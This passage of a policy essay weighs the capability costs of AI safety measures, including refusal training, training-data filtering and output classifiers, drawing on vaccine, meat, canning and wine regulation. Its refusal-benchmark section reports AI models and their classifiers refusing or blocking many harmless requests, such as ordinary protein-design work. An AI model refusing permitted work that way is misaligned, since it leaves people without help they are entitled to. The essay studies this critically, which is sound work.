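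The experiment by Huang and colleagues is good evidence that careless safety training can wreck a reasoning model, and a rule that required refusal training without checking capability could have that result. They also conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this order of training, but their experiment doesn't show that. Their safety training was a deliberately simple version of what companies do, with 1,000 examples, and took ten minutes on eight chips when it used blunt refusals. The blunt refusals all contained the same short piece of reasoning, so the model may have learned to stop thinking early as well as to refuse. However, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave the better trade-off.

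More careful training does much better. The method of Niu and colleagues, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, restricts safety training to changes that should leave other abilities alone. Inside the network, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. The researchers run general tasks through the model and collect the layer's inputs in another matrix, K, so the layer's outputs are WK. Safety training changes the weights by some amount Δ. If they allow only changes for which ΔK = 0, then

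(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

and the layer gives the same outputs as before on the general tasks. Harmful requests produce different inputs, so the change can still affect those. In practice few directions satisfy ΔK = 0 exactly, and the researchers also allow changes that come close.

With this method, Llama3-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 75.4% to 76.4%, while the success rate of attacks on the HarmBench test fell from 7.5% to 0.2%. Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score rose from 81.7% to 82.0%, and successful attacks fell from 13.8% to 0.5%. Across seven capability tests, most losses were at most one point, although Llama3's score for following instructions fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. The method protects only abilities that the general tasks exercise, and the researchers used just 1,000 examples of common sense, maths and code. Adding more examples protected capability better but made the model less safe.

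In the same experiments, BFPO, an earlier technique that mixes safety data with general data, raised GSM8K maths scores from 75.4% to 78.3% on Llama3 and from 81.7% to 83.9% on Qwen2.5. It also reduced successful HarmBench attacks on both models. The general data may have caused the maths gain, but a developer who uses BFPO could still get a model that is both safer and better at maths.

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) tries to explain why the tax varies so much. Young assumes that safety and each ability correspond to directions in the space of the model's internal states, and that training can move those states at most a distance B. If the safety direction is at an angle α to an ability's direction, the largest safety gain that leaves the ability unchanged is B sin α, which is B at 90° and B/2 at 30°. Young defines the tax rate for that ability as cos² α, which is 0 at 90°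 and 0.75 at 30°.

The tax rate measures how closely safety and capability are linked, but squaring removes the sign that would show whether they rise together. By the paper's own definitions, a rate of 1 can mean that the two directions coincide, so safety and capability rise together, or that they are opposite, so a gain in one reduces the other. Young considers only the second case and reads a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain reduces capability. A developer would also need the sign to know whether to worry.

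The theory also predicts that only part of the tax shrinks as models grow. The part that comes from a real overlap between safety and an ability stays. The rest comes from representing many unrelated features in limited space, and it shrinks roughly as m/d, where m is the number of unrelated abilities and d is the width of the model's internal states. With 100 such abilities, this part of the tax rate would be about 0.1 at a width of 1,000 and 0.01 at a width of 10,000. It wouldn't shrink if the number of abilities grew as fast as the width. Young says the theory's fit with earlier results is not evidence for it, because many other theories would fit them too. Developers could test the theory by plotting the tax on each task against model width.

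### Removing dangerous material from the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-designed comparison. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering out text related to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged about 8% of documents, and in one version a small language model then checked some of those and restored the harmless ones. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so those trained on filtered data saw some of the remaining text twice. The checking used about 0.83% as much computation as the training.

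Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the dangerous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The effect persisted through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about those topics, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A mandatory filter therefore has less benefit for a model with web access, but the same drawbacks.

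The word "unrelated" matters here because a filter is most likely to damage neighbouring subjects and the removed subject's own harmless uses. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and their largest filtered model answered ordinary people's health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. That counts as success in an experiment, but someone who works on vaccines would find a model with a similar gap in virology much less useful, even if its average score on general tests hadn't changed.

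Filtering could also make a model worse at refusing, since the model may not recognise what it should refuse. Researchers found this in earlier studies of toxic language, but Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. The difference may be that a model needs to have seen insults to recognise one, but can tell that a question is medical without knowing the answer.

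### Whether small-model results carry over

The fine-tuning and filtering experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and none was a frontier model. Researchers usually estimate effects on larger models by repeating the experiment at several sizes and extending the trend. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and expressed the lost capability as an equivalent reduction in training computation. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the equivalent reduction was about 30-fold. Both reductions grew with model size, so larger models did not overcome the filter.

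These results are encouraging about the filter's benefit, but they are weaker evidence about its harm to other capabilities. The researchers saw no noticeable loss on the subjects they wanted to keep, but they could use exam questions to check this only on the 1.8-billion-parameter models, because the smaller ones were too weak to give a signal. Frontier models can combine facts across many steps, so a gap in chemistry might hurt a long research task in ways that a multiple-choice test of a small model wouldn't reveal.

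The capability loss also varies between models of similar size. The safety-preference training that lowered Llama3-8B's GSM8K score by 13 points lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by only 1. A regulator should therefore be wary of estimates from somebody else's model, and would do better to ask each developer for paired runs using its own recipe, at increasing sizes, ending as close to the frontier as the developer can afford. Computation would also be a convenient unit for the loss. If a filtered model trained with 100 units of computation matches an unfiltered one trained with 97, the filter's effect is equivalent to losing about 3% of the training computation.

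### Classifiers that block outputs

Frontier developers have published much better data on the drawbacks of classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor a model's conversations and block dangerous ones. A classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so its drawbacks are added computing costs and blocked requests.

Anthropic's figures show how much engineering can reduce extra computation and refusals of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first prototype refused many harmless requests and used a lot of computation. The improved version of February 2025 added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version used 23.7% more computation, while its successor uses about 1% more and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

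Most of the saving in compute came from checking only some conversations thoroughly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first built a more robust classifier that reads the user's request and the model's answer together, which took 50% more compute than the old system. They then put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, so the more robust one examined only about 10% of traffic. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra compute but doesn't block anybody. Together with newer models and other optimisations, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Replacing the first stage with a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, which has already been computed, brought the total saving to more than 40-fold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the earlier system, reports early success in reducing false alarms by retraining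 on the kinds of harmless topics that the classifier tended to block.

These are the company's own measurements, and an average over all traffic doesn't show which users are affected most. A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but if biology made up 1% of requests and received all the false alarms, 5% of biology requests would be blocked.

The loss of usefulness also depends on where the developer sets the threshold, and in 2026 Anthropic moved it the other way. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, the company deliberately blocked many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes this safety margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. According to Kilo's *Fable before and after*, Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers diverted fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so that figure isn't comparable with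 the 0.05%. In September Anthropic reported fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but still more blocking than for Opus 5, a less restricted model.

Anthropic reduces the harm of a false alarm by sending a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the request goes to Opus 5, which is capable but knows less biology, so the user gets a weaker answer, which is usually better than no answer.

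Safeguards can complicate capability tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.2% to 55.6% in independent tests that triggered its safeguards. Someone who saw only the lower score might think the model was bad at science. Regulators should ask for both scores, since the higher one measures capability and the lower one is closer to what customers get.

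### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal needs its own test, with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because ordinary capability tests rarely contain questions that sound dangerous.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) built 47 sets of three protein-design requests for *RefusalBench*. Within each set, the task wording stays the same, but the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous germ, and then to a toxin or one of the most tightly controlled germs. They put the requests to 19 models five times each in May 2026, and overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

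The overall refusal rate is a poor measure of safety because it mixes justified refusals with mistaken ones. The researchers prefer Youden's J, which is the share of highest-risk requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. On the public leaderboard of Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company where the researchers work, xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 82% of the highest-risk requests and 3% of the harmless ones, for a J of 0.79. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 100% and 32%, for a J of 0.68. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus and was no better at refusing the highest-risk requests.

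J is only as reliable as the labels. One of the "highest-risk" requests asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which might also be a first step in designing an antidote, so some of the refusals that J counts as correct may be mistakes. The researchers also use such models in their own work and have a reason to dislike refusals. But the very high refusal rates on requests about ordinary human proteins don't depend on how anyone labels toxins.

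Developers report much lower refusal rates for their own models. A LessWrong review, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, cites Anthropic's finding that the model refused 0.23% of harmless requests. On RefusalBench the same model refused 33%, about 140 times the rate. Both figures could be accurate, because Anthropic's test covers a range of sensitive topics, while RefusalBench concentrates on one of the areas where the company is most cautious. Weidener and colleagues also think that most of the refusals came from safeguards around Anthropic's models rather than the models themselves, because 99.8% of the refusals carried the same reason code. Similarly, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports very low over-refusal by the model on general policy topics, though the classifiers around it block much more. For a customer, the relevant figure is the refusal rate of the whole system.

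Anthropic's other 2026 reports are mixed. In June Anthropic said that Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. In July it said that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of its recent models. An outside test suggests that a model can refuse more harmful requests without refusing many more harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen genetic sequences for danger, so a refusal left the sequence unscreened. Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the harmless ones. Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxin sequences but only 7% of the harmless ones. Haiku 4.5 did not refuse any sequences.

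Testers who check a limit on mistaken refusals, such as the one in China's standard, should include specialists' requests, because nearly every model could score well on everyday questions alone.

### Polio vaccine and clotting factor

Makers of biological products have faced the same problem. In April 1955 Cutter Laboratories in California released batches of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine that still contained live virus. The vaccine paralysed well over a hundred people and killed ten. Salk's process used formaldehyde to kill the virus, on the assumption that the amount of live virus would keep falling at a steady rate, as bacteria do in a heated vial. But clumps of material protected some of the virus from the formaldehyde, so the decline slowed before all of the virus was dead.

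New federal requirements added a filtration step during the formaldehyde treatment to remove the clumps, along with stricter tests for live virus. These changes made the vaccine safer, but the filtering also removed some of the killed virus that produces immunity, which made the vaccine less potent. The size of the loss varied between manufacturers and batches, so there is no single figure for it. The weaker vaccine was still very valuable, and US polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to under 6,000 in 1957. Manufacturers later learned to grow and purify the virus more efficiently, and the United States licensed a more potent version in 1987. Better engineering recovered much of the loss, as it did with Anthropic's classifiers, although it took three decades for the vaccine.

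Heat treatment of clotting factor shows why the loss has to be measured together with the safety gained. People with haemophilia A lack a clotting protein called factor VIII, and by the 1970s many of them injected a concentrate made from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors. One infected donor could contaminate a whole batch with hepatitis or, later, HIV. Heating the concentrate kills viruses but destroys some factor VIII, so manufacturers need more plasma for each dose.

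How manufacturers heated factor VIII concentrate made a large difference. Some heated the dry powder, for example at 60°C for 72 hours. This gave substantial protection against HIV, but Colombo and colleagues reported in 1985 that 11 of 13 previously untreated patients who received such a product developed hepatitis. A German company instead heated the concentrate as a liquid, at 60°C for 10 hours. That process lost more of the factor VIII, but Schimpf and colleagues reported in 1987 that none of 26 previously untreated patients caught hepatitis from the product. A regulator who compared only the yields would have chosen the dry method, and either method would have satisfied a rule that required only "heat treatment".

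## Estimating the cost in time, staff and lost producers

A process control can lower quality even if it doesn't change the model. Customers may wait longer for improvements, skilled staff may spend time on compliance instead of research, and small companies may leave the market. Researchers can't detect these effects by comparing a model trained with the required step to one trained without it. The best measurements come from US meat and poultry plants, which had to adopt new safety controls in the late 1990s.

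### How a delay becomes a loss of quality

Suppose a developer's model solves one more task out of 100 every month. If a required evaluation delays each release by a month, customers always have a model that solves one fewer task than the one they would otherwise have. The gap doesn't grow, because the developer can work on the next model while the evaluation runs.

The gap does grow if the developer responds by releasing less often. Switching from monthly releases to one every six months raises the average age of the latest public model from half a month to three months. Customers then lose another 2.5 tasks, for a total of 3.5, although the evaluation still takes only a month. A rule that requires a full evaluation for every small update is therefore more harmful than the length of the evaluation suggests. It also delays safety fixes, such as an update that closes a newly discovered way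 around the model's safeguards.

Evaluations vary widely in length. OpenAI says it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, although that included training as well as testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of the company's newer models had been given only days. Shorter testing lets companies release improvements sooner but leaves less time to find rare or unexpected failures.

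### The bill for the 1996 meat and poultry rule

In July 1996 the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), issued a rule on hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Like the rule for juice processors, it required each plant to write its own plan for controlling contamination and to keep records. It also required written cleaning procedures and *E. coli* tests, and set limits on *Salmonella*.

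FSIS expected the rule to cost the industry $1.0–1.2 billion over 20 years. A national survey of plants, described in the USDA Economic Research Service's *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments*, pointed to $570 million in one-off spending and $380 million a year after that. Over 20 years this comes to about $8.2 billion, or $4.6 billion with future spending discounted at 7% a year. Even the lower figure is about four times the forecast, and it excludes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

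The USDA Economic Research Service traces most of the gap to costs that FSIS left out of its forecast. The forecast covered planning, record-keeping, testing and a little equipment. It omitted much of the equipment that plants needed to reach the standard and the workers they hired to stay in compliance. Anyone who estimates the cost of an AI rule from the hours needed to write the documents risks leaving out similar costs.

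The rule still looked worthwhile on the USDA's figures. Using their most cautious method of valuing illness, the department's economists had estimated health savings of $1.9 billion a year. But they had assumed the rule would prevent 20% of the illnesses caused by meat and poultry.

The survey also gives a rough idea of which costs came from the safety measures and which from the way FSIS enforced them. Among cattle slaughterhouses, 36% named the cleaning procedures as the most beneficial part of the rule and only 6% as the most costly, while 23% named the HACCP plan as the most beneficial and 43% as the most costly. Of the 43 operators who wrote comments, about 60% thought the paperwork outweighed the benefits of the HACCP tasks, and about a quarter blamed inconsistent inspectors for much higher costs. Annoyed people are more likely to comment on a survey, but these complaints were mostly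 about the paperwork and inspectors, and a large majority accepted that the plans and tasks were necessary.

### Whether safety rules make production less efficient

The usual way to estimate the cost of a rule is to add a compliance bill to the ordinary cost of production. In simplified form,

total cost = C(y) + R

where y is the amount of meat a plant produces, C(y) is what it would cost to produce without the rule, and R is the compliance bill. This assumes that making the meat safer doesn't change how efficiently the plant works. Antle (2000), in *No Such Thing as a Free Safe Lunch*, tested that assumption against a model in which safety can affect the whole cost of production:

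total cost = C(y, s)

where s is the safety of the meat. Using census data on individual plants, Antle rejected the assumption that safety leaves efficiency unchanged. He estimated that the lost efficiency could plausibly cost more than the USDA's estimate of the benefits.

The plants' own reports fit Antle's result. About 25% said they got less saleable product after the rule, and only 2% said they got more. More than half had extra downtime with no offsetting reduction, for example because a new cleaning machine stopped the line when it broke. But shelf life increased by more than a week at 9% of plants and by a week or less at another 21%.

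An AI developer could lose efficiency in a similar way. Suppose a research team runs 50 small training experiments a week, and delays from a new approval process reduce that to 45. The compliance budget would include the wages of the people who approve the experiments, but not the loss of five experiments a week. Regulators should therefore ask developers how much they spent and how much their output of experiments and updates changed.

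### Small plants

The survey found that small plants had much higher costs per pound of meat than large ones. The table compares costs, in cents per pound, for the smallest and largest fifths of plants in each industry.

| Industry | Annual costs, smallest | Annual costs, largest | One-off costs, smallest | One-off costs, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle slaughter | 2.3 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
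| Hog slaughter | 1.6 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Poultry slaughter | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Cooked meat | 1.8 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Raw meat processing | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

One plant with 18 employees made so many products that it had to write 19 HACCP plans. Nine of the employees met weekly or every two weeks for 14 months, while another person worked on the plans half-time for two and a half years. The labour alone cost well over $100,000. The rules seemed to keep changing, and the four employees who attended separate training courses each came back with different requirements.

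In interviews for *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations* (Muth, Karns and colleagues, 2002), some large plants had added as many as 20 quality-control staff, while the smallest typically gave an existing employee, often the owner, another hour of work a day. But many small plants stopped making specialty, seasonal and ethnic products because they didn't want to write a plan for each one. The cost per pound doesn't include customers' loss of choice. *The Direct and Indirect Costs of Food-Safety Regulation* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009) similarly concludes that the rule favoured large, specialised plants over small, diversified ones. It also estimates that mandated tasks cost 160–500% more than letting plants choose how to meet the standards, except in chicken slaughter.

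Antle found that costs per pound depended on size only for the smallest plants. This conflicts with the survey less than it seems to, because his data covered only the 175 largest meat plants, as Muth and colleagues point out.

The number of plants that closed because of the rule is harder to estimate. Muth and colleagues counted the federally inspected red-meat slaughterhouses that closed or stopped slaughtering. Among plants with fewer than 10 employees or less than $2.5 million in sales, 12.5% did so between 1993 and 1996, before the rule applied, and 19.9% between 1996 and early 2000. The second period was longer, so the annual rate rose less, from about 4% to a little over 5%. New plants also opened at a higher rate, which the researchers attribute to the strong economy, and some apparent closures may have been plants that switched to state inspection.

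In a follow-up, *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation…*, Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007) found that small meat plants were more likely to close while the rule was coming into force than before, but less likely afterwards. This suggests that the rule brought some closures forward. For small poultry plants, the rule had little effect at first but may have affected closures later.

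Critics of regulation have made much larger claims. The Cato Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, cites a 42% fall in the number of cattle slaughterhouses between 1996 and 2003. But the number of red-meat slaughterhouses was already falling before 1996, and *Structural Change in the Meat and Poultry Industry and the Pathogen Reduction* found little evidence that events between 1987 and 2002 favoured either large or small plants. Some closures may have improved the average quality of meat. The USDA Economic Research Service had earlier found that processing plants with poor hygiene were more likely to close even before the rule. The rule probably caused some small slaughterhouses to close, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the decline.

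### What the meat rule achieved

According to FSIS's *Progress Report on Salmonella Testing of Raw Meat and Poultry Products, 1998-2003*, the share of chicken carcasses with *Salmonella* fell from 20.0% before the rule to 12.8% in 2003. For ground beef, the share fell from 7.5% to 1.7%. Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012) describes a USDA study estimating that the rule prevented 190,000 cases of *Salmonella* poisoning from chicken in the late 1990s.

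These comparisons are imperfect because the figures from before the rule gave more weight to plants that produced more meat, while the later ones counted every sample equally. Very small plants supplied about half of the ground beef samples in 2003, and only 1.2% of theirs were contaminated. The figure for large plants was 2.7%, still far below 7.5%. The evidence for chicken is weaker because contamination had fallen to 9.1% in 2000 before rising again, and WATTAgNet, a trade publication, notes that the laboratory methods had also changed.

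Customers probably drove part of the improvement. Restaurants, retailers and foreign buyers were demanding safer meat, and cattle slaughterhouses invested an average of about $180,000 each in safety measures the rule didn't require, on top of the $280,000 they spent to comply with it.

### Cost estimates for AI

AI has no equivalent of the meat survey, and the published estimates are mostly forecasts. In 2021 the European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act put the cost of compliance at €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. Together these are about 5–9% of the system's value. The estimate predates the final law and doesn't cover its separate duties for general-purpose models. The California and New York laws are too new for anyone to measure their long-run costs.

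Staff time may matter more than money, because few people have the skills to test a frontier model or secure its weights. The companies that signed the White House Accord, for example, will probably have to staff their new internal teams with people who already work on safety and security. Whether this is a loss depends on what those people were doing before. Moving an engineer from product features to computer security slows the product but makes theft less likely, while moving an expert in finding dangerous behaviour to filling in audit forms may weaken the evidence of safety.

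Outsiders can't estimate how much time and staff process controls take up from a company's announcement that it has hired a safety team. They need to know how many of the team are new hires, how many moved from other work, and what work stopped as a result. The company would be reporting this information itself, but an auditor could check it against payroll and project records.

### Fixed costs and exemptions

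Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a frontier AI law costs $5 million a year, mostly for audits, evaluations and a small compliance team. That is 1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Even if the larger company releases more models and pays ten times as much, its cost is only 0.1% of revenue. A start-up with $2 million in revenue would have to pay two and a half times its revenue.

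Exemptions can protect start-ups from compliance costs. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A training-compute threshold alone has a similar effect, because only well-funded companies can afford that much computation. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops that two US think tanks held on frontier AI regulation, consider this automatic exemption good for competition.

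Revenue and compute thresholds both leave gaps. A laboratory with billions from investors but few customers can fall below a revenue threshold while it trains a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using a company's annual spending on research or computation instead, which would cover that laboratory. A compute threshold can become outdated, and it gives developers a reason to count their compute in ways that keep the total below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to bank customers who split up large payments because US banks must report transactions above $10,000. Neither threshold covers a small company that takes a powerful model with public weights and removes its safeguards.

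The meat data also suggest that size is an unreliable measure of risk. Very small plants had the cleanest ground beef in 2003, but 16.7% of their chicken samples contained *Salmonella*, compared with 12.2% in large plants. The 16.7% figure comes from only 66 samples, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, a regulator that exempts small developers should do so because they can't afford the controls or because their models are less dangerous, and should check separately whether the models are less dangerous.

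### Whether regulation entrenches large developers

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it protects the companies that are already ahead. Those companies can spread its fixed costs over far more revenue, and they help write the standards, as the signatories of the Accord plan to do through their industry body. Toner and Fist also list the risk that powerful companies will capture the regulator.

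Current laws exempt small firms, which protects a start-up that builds applications on somebody else's model but is less help to a company about to cross the threshold. In the meat industry, the Economic Research Service expected medium-sized plants to come under the most pressure. The largest plants had tiny compliance costs per pound, and many of the smallest sold unusual products and could raise their prices. The AI equivalent of a medium-sized plant is a developer with slightly more than $500 million in revenue that competes directly with companies a hundred times larger.

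Even for that developer, a bill of 1% of revenue would be small compared with its computing costs. A delay could hurt it more, since a company with only one major model has nothing else to sell while it waits for an evaluation. Exempt companies may still face requirements from their customers. Large meat buyers imposed their own safety standards on suppliers, and a bank that buys AI services could similarly demand a safety framework from a developer that isn't legally required to have one.

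Regulators can help smaller firms without exempting them. FSIS eventually applied HACCP to plants of every size, but gave those with fewer than 10 employees two more years than the largest plants to adopt it. The Economic Research Service also suggested that the government might need to support small plants if extensive testing became mandatory, because many large plants already had their own laboratories. A publicly funded evaluation centre could provide similar support in AI, so that small developers face the same tests as large ones without building their own testing teams.

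## Writing the rule so that better methods stay lawful

The cost of a safety requirement depends partly on its wording. Meat plants, for example, generally paid more to carry out tasks that the government prescribed than to meet a standard in their own way. Prescribed methods also become outdated, and a rule written to restrain careless firms can then stop careful ones from adopting a better method.

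### Four ways to write one requirement

Suppose a legislature wants developers to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of their models. The table shows four ways to write that requirement and the work each one leaves to the regulator.

| Form | What the developer must do | What the regulator must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe | Filter the training data with a named keyword list and classifier | Pick a good method, then check that developers use it | A better filter is illegal until someone amends the rule |
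| Target with free choice of method | Keep the model's score on a weapons-knowledge test below a limit, even after fine-tuning | Design a test that predicts real danger | A poor test lets dangerous models through |
| Recipe with an equivalence clause | Use the named filter, or show that another method protects as well | Define "as well" and judge each claim | A slow or timid regulator turns it back into a fixed recipe |
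| Own approved plan | Write a plan, obtain approval and follow it | Judge every plan and every important change to it | Developers may avoid improvements that need a new approval |

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places such choices on a spectrum from specific rules to broad principles. It compares a speed limit of 70 miles per hour with a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed". The limit takes some thought to set but almost none to enforce. Under the duty, drivers must judge what speed is reasonable, and enforcers must then decide whether a driver's speed was reasonable in the conditions, such as 85 in the rain.

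A regulator needs to know a great deal to draft a fixed recipe, and needs technical judgement every year to approve plans. An equivalence clause requires both, because the regulator has to choose a decent method and later assess alternatives to it. This is much easier when everybody agrees on how to compare methods, as they do for canned food.

### Heat and time in canned food

The main danger in canned food is *Clostridium botulinum*, a bacterium whose spores survive boiling and can later produce a deadly toxin inside the sealed can. According to Ross, Sablani and Tang (2023), in *Preserving Ready-to-Eat Meals Using Microwave Technologies for Future Space Programs*, canners usually assume that each quarter of a minute at 121°C kills 90% of the remaining spores. Three minutes gives twelve such reductions, which cut the number of spores by a factor of a trillion.

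The spores die about ten times as fast for every 10°C of extra heat. The killing power of a process, in minutes at 121.1°C, is therefore

F = t × 10^((T − 121.1)/10)

where t is the heating time in minutes and T is the temperature. Any combination with F = 3 gives the same protection. At 141.1°C the power of ten is 100, so the time falls from 3 minutes to 0.03 minutes, or 1.8 seconds.

Heat also destroys flavour and vitamins, but this damage speeds up less as the temperature rises. Suppose it follows the same formula with 33 in place of 10:

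damage = t × 10^((T − 121.1)/33)

The slow process scores 3 and the fast one scores 0.03 × 10^(20/33), or about 0.12, so the fast process does about 1/25 as much damage while killing just as many spores. A rule that required heating for three minutes at 121.1°C would forbid the fast process.

The factor of 25 is close to a best case. *Effects of Microwave Pasteurization on the Quality and Shelf-Life* gives 33.1 as the usual figure for nutrients, but Ross and colleagues report values from 16 to 34, depending on the food and on whether the goal is to preserve taste, texture or appearance. With a value of 16, the fast process does only 5.6 times less damage. The killing formula also has limits. *Discussion of the Z-value to use in calculating the F0-value* (1996) finds little risk in extending it to between 132 and 138°C, but 141.1°C is slightly above that range.

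Heat also takes time to reach the middle of the food. A can of tuna about 10 centimetres wide takes 100 minutes in steam at 121°C. Hotter steam doesn't help much, because the outside overcooks while the centre warms up. The 1.8-second process therefore suits liquids that a factory can heat in a thin stream before packing them.

For solid meals, the improvement came from microwaves, which heat the inside of the food directly. Ross and colleagues compare 300-gram trays heated to kill microbes equally well. Near the surface, conventional heating did as much damage to the food as 279 minutes of cooking at 100°C, compared with 58 minutes for microwave heating. Tang led the development of the technology, so the comparison isn't disinterested, but tasters at a US Army centre also preferred the microwaved chicken dishes after three years of simulated storage.

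US law allowed these methods. The canning regulations, issued in 1973 after cases of botulism from badly processed cans, don't prescribe a time and temperature for each food. The relevant section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Establishing scheduled processes* (2024), requires "qualified persons having expert knowledge" to set the process using adequate facilities. They must allow for variations in commercial production, such as a change of supplier, and keep complete records permanently. The section lists acceptable scientific methods but lets experts use others. The company files the process with the FDA, and inspectors can compare the factory's temperature charts with the filing.

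Two new sterilisation technologies passed through this system in 2009. In February, the FDA accepted the first filing for sterilisation that combines heat with high pressure, according to Illinois Institute of Technology's *NCFST Receives Regulatory Acceptance of Novel Food Sterilization Process* (2009). Washington State University's *WSU Microwave Technology Earns Second FDA Approval* reports that the agency approved the microwave process for mashed potatoes in October and later for salmon in sauce. The salmon needed separate approval because it heats less evenly, so success with mashed potatoes didn't prove that the process was safe for it.

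The same regulations were much less flexible about thermometers. FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Low Acid Canned Food 14* explains that nearly every cooker had to have a mercury-in-glass thermometer as its reference instrument. Manufacturers had reliable electronic sensors long before FDA's *Temperature-Indicating Devices; Thermally Processed Low-Acid Foods Packaged in Hermetically Sealed Containers* (2011) allowed other devices. Removing an old prescribed method can take even longer. The US Department of Agriculture proposed in 2001 to drop its prescribed treatments for killing trichinae, a parasitic worm in pork. So much time passed that it had to ask for comments again in 2016, and it completed the change in FSIS's *Elimination of Trichinae Control Regulations and Consolidation of Thermally Processed Commercially* (2018). An agency that prescribes a method should therefore include the equivalence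 clause from the start.

A few AI controls have measures that could partly replace F. A regulator could compare two data filters by how much fine-tuning on dangerous text each one withstands, the test that O'Brien and colleagues used. Two limits on a cluster's outgoing connection are equivalent if a thief would need the same time to copy the weights under either one. Safety training has no such measure, so the regulator would mostly have to trust the judgement of a developer who claimed that a new method was equivalent.

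### Chianti's white grapes

Italy's 1967 rules for Chianti, a red wine from Tuscany, required 10 to 30% white grapes. They drew on Baron Bettino Ricasoli's nineteenth-century formula, although he recommended white grapes only for wine that people would drink young. White grapes were plentiful and stretched the harvest, but they made the wine paler and thinner, and it didn't keep as well.

Some leading producers gave up the Chianti name to make better wine. The Antinori family sold its 1971 Tignanello as plain table wine, the lowest legal category, and removed all white grapes from the blend in 1975. In 1977 the Montevertine estate made Le Pergole Torte entirely from Sangiovese, the main red grape of Chianti. Such wines soon sold for more than most Chianti, even though the Chianti label was supposed to guarantee quality.

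In 1984 the minimum share of white grapes in Chianti Classico, the historic centre of the region, fell to 2%. Since 1996 producers there have been allowed to make the wine from Sangiovese alone. White grapes were banned from the 2006 vintage, so the rules took about forty years to go from requiring them to forbidding them. Chianti Classico's reputation recovered, though Tignanello still doesn't use the Chianti name. Growers had also replanted their vineyards with better vines and reduced their yields, so the rule changes don't explain all of the recovery.

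Wine rules also protect a regional style, and a buyer might reasonably want the traditional blend even if critics prefer another. The larger difference from AI is that nobody has to make Chianti. Antinori could leave the appellation, and the price of Tignanello then showed that the recipe was a bad one. A developer can't opt out of a binding training rule, so a better method might never get a public trial. Regulators who prescribe a method could allow developers to test other methods under supervision, on models the developers don't release.

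### Medicine factories before and after 2002

US medicine manufacturing shows how a company's own approved plan can also keep its methods from changing. The GMP regulations are fairly broad, and the word "current" in their full name, *current* good manufacturing practice, lets the standard rise as the industry improves. But the FDA's approval of a drug also covers how it is made. A company making a major change to the process had to apply to the FDA and wait for permission before selling drugs made the new way, and often had to do the same in other countries.

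Many drug companies therefore didn't change approved processes. They mixed a batch, stopped, sent samples to a laboratory and waited, while makers of other products used sensors to adjust production as it ran. The drugs weren't necessarily unsafe, but factories threw away or reworked batches that better control would have saved.

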